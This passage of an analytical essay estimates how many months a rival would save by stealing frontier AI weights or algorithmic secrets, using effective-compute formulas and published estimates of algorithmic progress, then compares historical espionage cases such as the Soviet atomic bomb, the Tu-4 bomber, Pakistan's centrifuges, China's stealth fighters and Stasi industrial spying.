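The formula supports his second point. If China is two months behind and needs three months to copy a model, the stolen model will be behind China's own best work by the time it arrives. Even instantly stealing a one-month-old model could gain China at most a month, though a month matters a great deal when research is moving 25 times faster than normal. A researcher who had commented on a draft of the scenario later guessed that China would steal again after all, because developers were moving towards smaller models and because better compression could make the files quicker to copy.

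## How much time do stolen algorithmic secrets save?

At the growth rates RAND cites, a rival that steals everything a leading developer has learned in the past six months saves about two and a half months. Most other estimates of how fast methods improve imply a saving of two to four months. The saving is less than six months because better methods account for only part of the frontier's progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, for which the rival needs its own chips.

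### Effective compute and the basic calculation

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes efficiency as a saving in compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, a developer who adopts it can train as if it had twice as many chips.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite growth of about fivefold a year in the compute used to train frontier models, and a further gain of about threefold a year from better methods. Effective compute at the frontier has therefore grown about 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. The RAND team did not try to estimate the effect of a theft, but these two rates are enough for a rough calculation.

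Suppose a rival has one fifth of the leader's compute and its methods are six months old. Half a year of better methods is worth a factor of √3, or about 1.7, so the rival's shortfall in effective compute is

5 × √3 = 8.7 times

The frontier needs 12 × ln 8.7 / ln 15 = 9.57 months to grow 8.7-fold, so the rival is 9.57 months behind. If it steals all six months of methods, only the fivefold shortfall in compute remains, which leaves it 12 × ln 5 / ln 15 = 7.13 months behind. The theft saves about 2.4 months.

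The same steps work for any number of months:

months saved = months of secrets × ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.41 × months of secrets

This rule doesn't depend on the rival's compute, but that compute limits how far theft can close the gap. Even if the rival in the example stole every method, it would stay seven months behind until it got more chips. With one sixteenth of the leader's compute, roughly China's position relative to the United States, it would stay 12 months behind.

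That last figure is close to the lag that 80,000 Hours gives for China on computing power alone, but nearly twice the measured lag. The formula overstates how far behind some real rivals are because it leaves out distillation and treats a country's total stock of chips as the size of one training run.

To save even one year at these rates, a thief would need about 30 months' worth of secrets that he could not have learned any other way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make a strong claim when they write that leaked methods could compress years of AI progress for an adversary.

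Stolen methods save more time if compute grows more slowly. If compute only doubled each year, six months of secrets would save 3.7 months (6 × ln 3 / ln 6), because methods would account for more of the frontier's progress. This case is realistic, since Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

### How fast do methods improve?

The threefold figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who analysed language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its size *N* and the amount of training text *D*. They then assumed that better methods make both seem larger as the years pass:

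N_eff = N × exp(*a*(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(*b*(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates of improvement. The fitted rates imply that the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year.

This method assumes that all developers in a given year are equally efficient. That assumption is a poor fit for a question about secrets, which are valuable only because some developers have better methods than others. One of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate acknowledges in an Epoch AI article that this could have made the result far too high or too low. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, not the later stages that taught models to reason at length.

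Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and then related a model's score *C* to its training compute *F*:

C = *k* × ln F + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Within each family of Meta's Llama models, the methods are the same but the amount of compute differs, so comparing the models isolates *k*, which averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of improvement in methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

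This estimate is fragile because only 12 models determine *k*. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold gain per year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a 20-fold gain. With the margins of error, the yearly gain ranges from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50.

The same data also give an estimate of the time saved that doesn't depend on how fast compute grows. Frontier scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 of that to better methods. Methods would then account for 54% of the progress, and six months of secrets would save 3.2 months. With their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units for the contribution of methods, the time saved would be between 1 and 5.5 months.

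The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI found the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median across the scores was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted towards the scores with better data was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60.

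The compute required fell by a factor of 2 a year for one score and by a factor of about 30,000 for another. A critic of the MIRI analysis objected that two models distorted the results, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers reportedly used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. MIRI's analyst removed both and still found a median factor of 16 a year and an average of 44, and the critic withdrew the objection. They also agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low for this kind of progress. The analyst's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

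MIRI's figures measure catch-up, or how quickly it becomes cheaper to match something that already exists. Unlike the leader, followers can train on the leader's outputs (distillation), know that the goal is achievable, and may already have some of the leader's methods. An estimate of 60 times a year therefore includes gains from distillation and past leaks, which a new theft cannot provide again.

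Several lower estimates agree closely, but they support one another less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three with halving times of six to eight months. One is the 2024 estimate from past training runs, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is based on the falling price of running finished models.

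Epoch AI's article reviews most of this work and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The table applies the rule to the main estimates, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) got the lowest estimate, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by adding up the effects of individual inventions.

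| Source | Yearly gain from better methods | Months saved by six months of secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, individual inventions | 2.1 times | 1.9 |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, citing earlier work | 3 times | 2.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, combined benchmarks | 6 times | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3.5 |
| MIRI, catch-up, median | 16 times | 3.8 |
| MIRI, catch-up, weighted average | 60 times | 4.3 |

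Estimates of the rate differ much more than the time savings they imply. A rate of 60 is 20 times a rate of 3, but it less than doubles the time saved. Faster progress in methods makes the stolen secrets more powerful, but it also makes the frontier move faster, so each month of lag is a larger gap. Under this rule, the saving can never exceed the six months that the secrets cover.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

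The calculation assumes that a method helps a small developer as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models with and without some of the main methods invented in the past decade. Most of these methods saved less than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped, so together they cut compute by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. A thief who steals several methods should therefore expect to save less compute than their separate effects suggest.

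One change, the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, differed from the rest because its advantage grew with the size of the training run. The team found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, the gain would be about 350 times. The largest runs that year used far more compute than that.

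By this estimate, such a model takes about 3,360 times less compute to train than it would have with 2012 methods, but for a tiny training run the gain could be as little as 20 times. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training text account for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The team concludes that larger developers have benefited more than smaller ones from better methods.

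This reduces the value of a theft more for thieves with less compute. Between the tiny run and the typical notable model of 2023, compute rises by a factor of about 1.3 million and the gain from better methods by a factor of 168. If the gain rises steadily with compute, a developer with one fifth of that model's compute would still gain a factor of about 1,900, and a group with one thousandth would gain a factor of about 270. The effect is therefore modest for a large Chinese laboratory and severe for a university or a criminal group.

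The work also raises a more serious problem for the months-saved rule. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule are public, so any rival already has both. If most of the measured progress since their publication came from running them at larger scale, the secrets of the past six months would improve efficiency by much less than a factor of √3. The remaining inventions in the team's total improved efficiency by only 2.6 times over 11 years, or 9% a year. At that rate, six months of secrets would save about a week.

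However, a week is too low an estimate for 2026. The team left better training data and text-splitting methods out of its total because the evidence was so uncertain, and it stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning became central to frontier models. Developers now have many secrets in these areas. The experiments were also tiny. Epoch AI objects that the results for large models depend on extending trends over several orders of magnitude of compute, and that those trends could change.

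A secret can be more valuable to a rival with few chips if its benefits appear only in very large training runs. Such a rival is unlikely to discover the method on its own, and might reject it after a disappointing small test. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute make these methods harder to find as well as harder to use. A theft would give the rival a method it lacked the compute to find.

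Their results also suggest that thefts vary widely in value. If progress consists of many small refinements and rare large breakthroughs, most stolen methods will save days or weeks, while a few could save many months. A method that doubles efficiency saves 12 × ln 2 / ln 15, or about three months, which is more than all the methods from an average half-year combined.

### One theft or a steady leak

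The 2.4 months in the example is the time saved as of the day of the theft. How that saving changes afterward depends on why the rival was six months behind.

If the rival's researchers are as good as the leader's and only started later, they can build on the stolen methods as fast as the leader does, and the rival keeps its gain. If the rival usually waits until new methods become public or spread through hiring, it will soon fall behind again. Three months after the theft, the stolen methods are still worth 1.2 months, and after six months the advantage is gone.

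A rival of the second kind gains much more from a spy who keeps sending new methods than from a single theft. If each secret arrives one month after its discovery, the rival's methods stay one month old instead of six. This saves about two months (5 × 0.41) for as long as the leak lasts. Over two years, a single theft would save this rival an average of 0.3 months, and the steady leak about 2.0.

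Even with a perfect leak, the time saved by stealing secrets every month does not accumulate, because each new batch only replaces methods that have gone out of date. The rival with one fifth of the compute stays at least seven months behind unless it acquires more chips or becomes better at research than the developer it steals from.

Both kinds of theft take time to help the rival, since most training methods can't improve a model that already exists. If the rival needs three months to adopt a new method and train a model with it, the methods in its finished model are three months old, and a complete theft saves 1.2 months instead of 2.4. Methods for improving or running a finished model help sooner, and they are the ones that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider cheap enough for small teams to use on open-weight models.

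### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is probably tacit knowledge. A stolen recipe may list every step and still fail for people who have never used it. Even with public methods, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using an older training algorithm with large batches of data. Researchers had long considered that algorithm inferior for transformers, until a later study nearly closed the gap by choosing the right settings. A thief who copies the method but not the settings could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

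Independent rediscovery also limits the value of a secret, because stealing a method saves only the time until the rival would have had it anyway. In the example, the rival's methods are "six months old" in the sense that new ideas take six months to reach it legally. If the rival's own team would have found a particular secret in a month, stealing it saves one month, even if the leader has kept it for two years.

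Some stolen methods don't work well on the rival's hardware. A change in the model's design or training data usually works on any chip, but low-level code written for one company's processors may have to be rewritten for another's. Much of what Linwei Ding took from Google was of this kind. If half of the stolen gain depends on hardware the rival doesn't have, the time saved in the example falls from 2.4 months to 1.2.

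Other omissions make the formula's estimate too low. Efficiency estimates are based on the number of calculations in a training run, so they leave out methods that do the same calculations faster or with less energy, and methods that mainly make long training runs fail less often. Gundlach and colleagues mention both kinds, with FlashAttention as an example of the first. Either kind would be valuable to a rival with few chips.

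Stolen records of failed experiments could save even more time, because a developer spends much of its compute testing ideas before it commits to a large training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its V3 model covered only the final training run, not the earlier research. Failed ideas can be expensive to identify. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

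If a rival spends half its compute on experiments and the stolen results let it skip half of them, it can move the freed compute to its main training run. That run then grows by half, which is worth 12 × ln 1.5 / ln 15, or 1.8 months. Both shares are illustrative, but the gain is almost as large as the gain from the methods themselves. It is also easier to remember that an idea failed than to remember some of the methods.

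Nobody has measured the net effect of these corrections. Two to three months still seems a reasonable estimate of the time a well-staffed laboratory with similar chips would save by stealing all of another laboratory's secrets from a six-month period. Thefts are rarely complete, though, and a rival that got a third of the gain would save less than a month.

### Are secrets worth more than weights?

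Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting algorithmic secrets before weights in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods used to build the model. He expected weights to become critical later, once models could do AI research by themselves. Because the methods for building those models were already taking shape, he thought developers needed to secure their secrets years before their weights. He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

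Aschenbrenner estimated that American secrets could be worth as much to China as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. At RAND's growth rates, a tenfold increase equals 10 months of frontier progress and a hundredfold increase equals 20 months. These savings are far larger than in the example because he assumed that secrets would accumulate for years. With methods improving threefold a year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build and a hundredfold advantage about four.

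He reasoned that so many companies had decent models because researchers had published nearly everything until a few years earlier. Leading laboratories had since stopped publishing their advances, so he expected American developers to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. He also thought the secrets could be protected, since perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed out that trading firms keep valuable secrets even though someone could reveal them in an hour's conversation.

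The wide gap has not appeared, and estimates in 2026 put followers three to nine months behind. One explanation is that the secrets did leak, as Aschenbrenner feared. His essay quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. Andreessen offered no evidence, but if he was right, today's lags already reflect a steady leak, and another theft would save followers almost no time.

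The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a different explanation. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he argues that AI progress comes mainly from more and better training data. Rivals can collect such data by distilling a commercially available model, but they can't distil the settings and design tricks behind it. If those tricks drove most of the progress, he reasons, followers would find it harder to keep up than they do. The argument is suggestive, but he overlooks the possibility that the tricks spread through hiring or theft.

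Patel's view has some experimental support. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), he and a co-author took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations to separate the effects of newer recipes and newer text, and found that the text mattered more. But the experiment could include only published recipes, so it can't show how much unpublished ones help. Like the work by Gundlach and colleagues, it also used small training runs.

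If data do matter most, the most valuable secrets may be methods for producing and selecting data. A thief could use these methods widely, but would still have to pay for the experts, practice tasks and computing time needed to build a training set with them.

Reasoning models are a good test of Aschenbrenner's argument, because he named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthrough. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from 10 times more compute. That is as large a gain as Aschenbrenner expected, and by the rule above it equals a lead of ten months. Yet DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. Outsiders could see from the product that the approach worked, and DeepSeek may also have distilled OpenAI's models. A lead might last longer if the product didn't reveal the breakthrough behind it.

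His ranking of secrets above weights holds up better than his figures. The rival in the example, 9.6 months behind, would save 2.4 months by stealing six months of methods. If it instead stole a two-month-old model and used it as a research assistant, the formula for stolen weights gives a lasting gain of 1.2 months using Redwood Research's guess about how much AI speeds up progress, or 2.3 months using Kwa's central estimate. By these estimates, the methods are worth somewhat more, provided that the thief gets all of them and can use them.

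Stolen weights and stolen secrets are already close in value, and the balance will shift toward weights if AI becomes more useful in research. Once a stolen model speeds up the rival's overall progress by about 1.5 times, it is worth more than the six months of secrets. For a rival without a strong research team or enough chips to train a frontier model, the weights are already more useful.

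## How much time did espionage save in past weapons programmes?

The time savings in the last two sections come from formulas, because nobody has measured what a rival gained from a stolen AI model or method. Weapons programmes have a longer history of theft, and historians know how some of those thefts turned out. By most estimates, spies brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by six months to two years. Copying American aircraft probably gave the Soviet Union a heavy bomber one to four years sooner. Designs taken from the Netherlands plausibly saved Pakistan several years. Analysts disagree about whether stolen files helped China build stealth fighters sooner.

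### The Soviet atomic bomb

When the Second World War began, Soviet physicists were working on the same nuclear questions as their Western colleagues. David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb project, describes its origins in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Two Soviet physicists used a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain to calculate that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium. Peierls reached the same conclusion, and recalled in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to publish the paper. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped most of the Soviet work, while Britain and the United States continued theirs.

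Soviet intelligence heard about Anglo-American plans for an atomic bomb in September 1941, according to an official history published by the US Energy Department. A month later, a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report that judged a bomb feasible. Moscow did nothing with it for about a year. The German army was approaching the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected that the report was a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942. Its head, Igor Kurchatov, read the report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

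The best-known spies worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist on the British team, and Ted Hall was an American physicist who decided at 19 to pass on secrets. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *Why spy?* that Fuchs and the others gave the Soviet Union a reasonably complete understanding of how the main American design was meant to work. Hall and Fuchs used different couriers, so Moscow could compare two separate accounts.

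The Soviet Union still had to produce the uranium and plutonium, which required an industry that did not yet exist. Holloway estimates that the whole project employed at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. After the Americans bombed Hiroshima that August, Stalin made the project his top priority and told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on it. About half of them searched for or mined uranium, over 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made the nuclear material.

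In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. Earlier that year, Soviet scientists had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reportedly said the find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Its crash programme took about 48 months, slightly longer than the 45 or so months the Americans had needed from Roosevelt's go-ahead in October 1941, even though the Soviets had the American design. But the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and destroyed much of the country's industry, so the project might have taken even longer without the stolen information.

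### Why estimates for the bomb differ

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that all the atomic spies together saved about two years. Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995).

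The highest figure is five years. According to History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme*, a friend who wrote a biography of Norwood claims that she alone saved the Soviet Union that much time by helping it overcome problems with its reactors. If so, the first Soviet test would have come in 1954 without her. This is hard to believe, because the project had hundreds of thousands of workers and several other spies.

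These estimates depend on when the Soviet Union would have succeeded without spies, which nobody can observe. According to History Today, American intelligence predicted in 1946 that the first Soviet bomb might come between 1950 and 1953. If a project without stolen secrets would have met that forecast, spying saved between four months and a little over four years. Many Western officers and politicians had expected the Soviet Union to need far longer because they considered it backward, according to The New York Review of Books. Using their expectation as the baseline overstates how much time spying saved.

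The estimates also depend on what was holding the project up. A bomb needs both a working design and enough nuclear material. If the designers need *D* months and the mines and plants need *M* months, and both start at once, the bomb is ready after whichever is longer. A theft that shortens the design work from *D*₀ to *D*₁ therefore saves

max(*D*₀, *M*) − max(*D*₁, *M*)

Suppose the material for a bomb takes 48 months to produce, and the design takes 60 months without spies and 36 with them. The theft shortens the design work by 24 months but brings the bomb forward by only 12, because the material isn't ready until month 48. If the design would have taken 45 months without spies, the theft saves no time at all. Chips can limit the value of stolen AI methods in much the same way.

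Wellerstein writes that making the nuclear material is most of the work of building a bomb. The spies provided some information about this too, but Soviet scientists had to work out most of it themselves. He thinks it is quite difficult to say how much time spying saved, partly because the Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the American results and repeated all the work independently.

Soviet scientists had good reason to check the stolen information. A spy could make a mistake, the Americans could plant false information, and a method that worked with American equipment might fail with Soviet equipment. Checking used up some of the time the theft had saved. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed their information was behind the project's success. According to History Today, angry scientists responded by publishing the secret record of their own work. They agreed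 that the intelligence had helped them avoid false trails, but said it had left them many questions to answer.

Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without espionage, but more slowly. A saving of six months to two years fits that view and the 1946 forecast. The shortage of uranium makes the lower half of that range more likely.

### The copied B-29

The Soviet Union got the American B-29 bomber without spies. During the war it twice asked the United States for B-29s, and the United States refused. Three B-29s then landed on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union kept the aircraft after returning the crews.

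The leading Soviet designer, Andrei Tupolev, was already working on a long-range bomber, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*. In June 1945 Stalin ordered him to copy the B-29 instead. To build the copy, called the Tu-4, Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, used another for test flights and kept a third intact as a model, CBS News reports.

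Even with three complete aircraft to study, Soviet industry had to learn to make every part. *Tupolev Tu-4*, published by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, gives figures of 105,000 parts and more than 900 factories. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* describes severe problems at many of these factories. Soviet industry already had some relevant experience that it had acquired legally, since the Tu-4's Soviet-designed engines had cylinders like those of an American engine that the Soviet Union had made under licence.

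The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order, and entered large-scale service in 1949. According to Ingenium, the Soviet air force had not expected a bomber of Soviet design until the early 1950s. If that means 1950 to 1953, the copy arrived one to four years sooner. Copying saved more time than that if the expected date was optimistic, which it may have been, since Tupolev's own bomber was already late.

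The Tu-4 was already an old design when it entered service, because the B-29 had been in combat since 1944. Soviet jet bombers began replacing it in 1954. One to four years was therefore a large share of the copy's useful life.

### Pakistan's centrifuges

In May 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a major subcontractor of Urenco. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, built centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations, but enriched uranium can also be used in bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that Khan was supposed to see only lower-level confidential material, but gained access to top-secret files on every part of the process. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs he had copied.

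Nonpro Archive's *Part 1* (2021), based on Dutch documents, found no sign that Khan took the job in order to steal. After he left, he kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information. He could still travel to the Netherlands for several years because the seriousness of what he had done did not become known until 1979.

Pakistan had no working enrichment plant before the theft. Even with Khan's designs, it still needed the materials, equipment and people to build one. It bought much of what it needed abroad, including 6,200 steel tubes that were probably for centrifuges. In July 1976 the prime minister gave Khan his own laboratory after conflicts with the country's atomic energy commission.

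The laboratory had working prototypes in 1978 and first enriched uranium that April, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005). *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) reports an interview in which Khan said the laboratory reached 90% enrichment in early 1983. He also said that in December 1984 he told Pakistan's president a weapon was ready to test at a week's notice.

By these dates, Pakistan took 28 months from Khan's return to enrich any uranium and nine years to have a weapon. About three-quarters of that time came after the first enrichment. Khan had reason to exaggerate his success, and the rival atomic energy commission also developed nuclear weapons. Pakistan did not test a weapon until 1998, so no public test from that time can confirm his date.

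The time Pakistan saved is harder to estimate than the time saved on the Tu-4, because Pakistan had no advanced project of its own to compare with. A report by the American contractor Union Carbide, published by the National Security Archive, gives indirect evidence. Union Carbide thought that even a relatively undeveloped country could build a small secret centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. If so, Pakistan could have built a plant without Khan's designs, but it would have taken longer. Khan plausibly saved Pakistan several years, since he had brought back the results of other people's development work, but this is a guess.

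Pakistan may also have benefited from a continuing leak. Arms Control Wonk's *When Did Pakistan Stop Theiving?* discusses similarities between a later Pakistani centrifuge and one that Urenco developed between 1979 and 1983, after Khan had left. If Pakistan copied the Urenco design, someone other than Khan must have supplied it. The Washington Institute notes that Iran first acquired its enrichment technology from Pakistan, so the original theft helped Iran too.

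### Stolen files and China's stealth fighters

Chinese hackers allegedly copied a lot of data in 2007 on the F-35, an American stealth fighter designed to be hard to detect by radar. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes several intrusions into Pentagon servers between 2007 and 2011, in which hackers gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999.

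Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, argue in *International Security* that all this helped China much less than people assume. Their article compares China's J-20 stealth fighter with the older American F-22. It does not examine the Chinese jet that The Fiscal Times' *How China Is Catching Up on Stealth Technology with a Knockoff F-35* describes as a copy of the F-35.

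Gilli and Gilli argue that a country that wants to copy a weapon needs factories, laboratories and experienced staff able to use foreign designs. It also needs the original makers' knowledge, much of which is tacit and spread across a large organisation. Both have become harder to acquire as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so no single defector could explain how to build it.

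In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, although it had little access to British technology and its naval leaders had ignored early intelligence about the ship. German companies could use what they already knew about steel and chemicals. A modern aircraft manufacturer gets much less help from civilian industry, because few civilian products need the same precision. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil its ability to avoid radar.

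China launched the J-20 project in the late 1990s and put the aircraft into service in 2017. The F-22 had also taken about 20 years, from the mid-1980s to 2005. The Gillis judge the J-20 inferior in stealth, engines and probably software. China spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, yet one of the engines intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. According to an anonymous source, engineers still had not found the main cause of the engine's problems by 2018.

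The comparison of development times is weaker evidence than it looks. The Pentagon intrusions began about ten years after the J-20 project did, so the stolen files could not have saved time at the start. China also had less experience than the United States, having previously built combat aircraft only to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so without foreign help it might have needed 30 years. The J-20 entered service about 12 years after the F-22, roughly the gap between the starts of the two projects, so China neither caught up nor fell further behind.

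### Replies to the Gillis

Robert Farley, who studies military technology, thought the Gillis' argument was strong when applied to the most advanced weapons. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he objected that much of the military technology that spreads between countries, such as cruise missiles, is easier to master. He also questioned the comparison between *Dreadnought* and the F-22. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis replied that China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth. They pointed out that even a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

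Andrea and Mauro Gilli's article had criticised the political scientist Michael Horowitz for writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2019). The Gillis told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that the most common objection was that a determined government will find a way to copy a technology. They answered that some manufacturing skills take years of practice, however determined the government is. Engineers and defence managers mostly agreed with the Gillis, while the objections came largely from political scientists.

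Other analysts give foreign technology a larger role. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of China's current military capabilities to a strategy of absorbing technology from abroad, though it agrees that advanced technology is hard to copy. Testimony published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, attributes China's advances to both foreign technology, some of it stolen, and better Chinese manufacturing.

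These views are compatible, because foreign technology can greatly improve a country's weapons without bringing them level with the best. Mauro Gilli himself told Gady that having foreign designs is much better than not having them. He added that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out important details or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. The Gillis' evidence also ends in early 2019, so it doesn't show how much China has improved its engines since.

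### Time saved and resources saved

Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told the Senate in 2013 that cyber espionage saves America's adversaries both time and resources, according to The Fiscal Times. But a theft can save the recipient a lot of money or labour without helping it finish much sooner, or the reverse.

Suppose a project has ten possible ways to solve a problem, only one of which works, and needs six months to try each. A rich project gives each approach its own team and has the answer after six months. If a spy reveals which one works, the project needs one team instead of ten, but the work still takes six months. A poor project with only one team would have to try the approaches in turn, which would take 33 months on average, so the same information saves it 27 months.

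Stalin's project was closer to the rich one, since it pursued several routes to the bomb at once. Kurchatov wrote that intelligence made it possible to bypass many labour-intensive phases of the research, according to Carnegie Corporation. Some of that benefit was probably fewer wasted experiments rather than an earlier test. Having to repeat the American work also reduced the labour saved.

The Soviet Union saved time on the Tu-4, its copy of the American B-29 bomber, by spending heavily. Stalin could order hundreds of factories to work on it, which few other governments could have done.

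The Gillis cite an estimated price of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14% to 20%, but those prices imply 16% to 30%. The saving may have little to do with espionage, because wages are lower in China and, by the Gillis' account, the J-20 is a worse aircraft.

Wellerstein explains that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, meant secrecy to make other countries spend more and wait longer for a bomb. Groves would not have expected it to stop them forever.

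### Copies that failed

The Soviet atomic bomb, the Tu-4 bomber and Pakistan's centrifuges are famous because they worked. Failed copies attract less attention, so the average time saved in famous cases will overestimate how much time a typical theft saves.

The Gillis describe several cases in which access to a foreign design was not enough to reproduce it. A spy ring led by John Walker helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to make them. China had a licence to build a Russian fighter and then tried to produce its own version, the J-11. At one point the J-11's Chinese engine, the WS-10, reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Russian original. Asia Times reports that China struggled to develop the WS-10 despite ready access to a comparable Russian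 engine.

Copying can fail even with the owner's help. Japan developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16 after decades of cooperation with American arms manufacturers. The F-2 was no better than the F-16 version it was based on and cost at least twice as much to build. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material it had once made for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experienced staff had left.

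The Gillis' choice of examples may create the opposite bias. Stealth fighters are among the hardest things to copy, so this example probably understates what a thief gains from simpler technology. Successful thefts can also stay secret, especially when the thief improves an existing product and outsiders can't tell where the improvement came from. Historians can discuss the Soviet bomb in such detail only because Russia later opened many of its records. Economists who studied the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, could similarly include thefts that never became famous.

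## What do economic studies and industrial cases show about theft and catching up?

The fullest record of industrial espionage comes from East Germany, where the Stasi logged what its informants in the West sent home. Two economists estimate from these files that, without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. East Germany still stayed far behind, as did the Soviet Union after it copied IBM's computers. These cases are a fair guide to what stolen algorithmic secrets are worth, but a weaker one for stolen weights, which a thief can copy perfectly and use without building a factory.

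### Twenty years of Stasi reports

The estimate comes from Glitz and Meyersson (2020), *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, in the American Economic Review. They explain the method at length in a June 2017 working paper with the same title.

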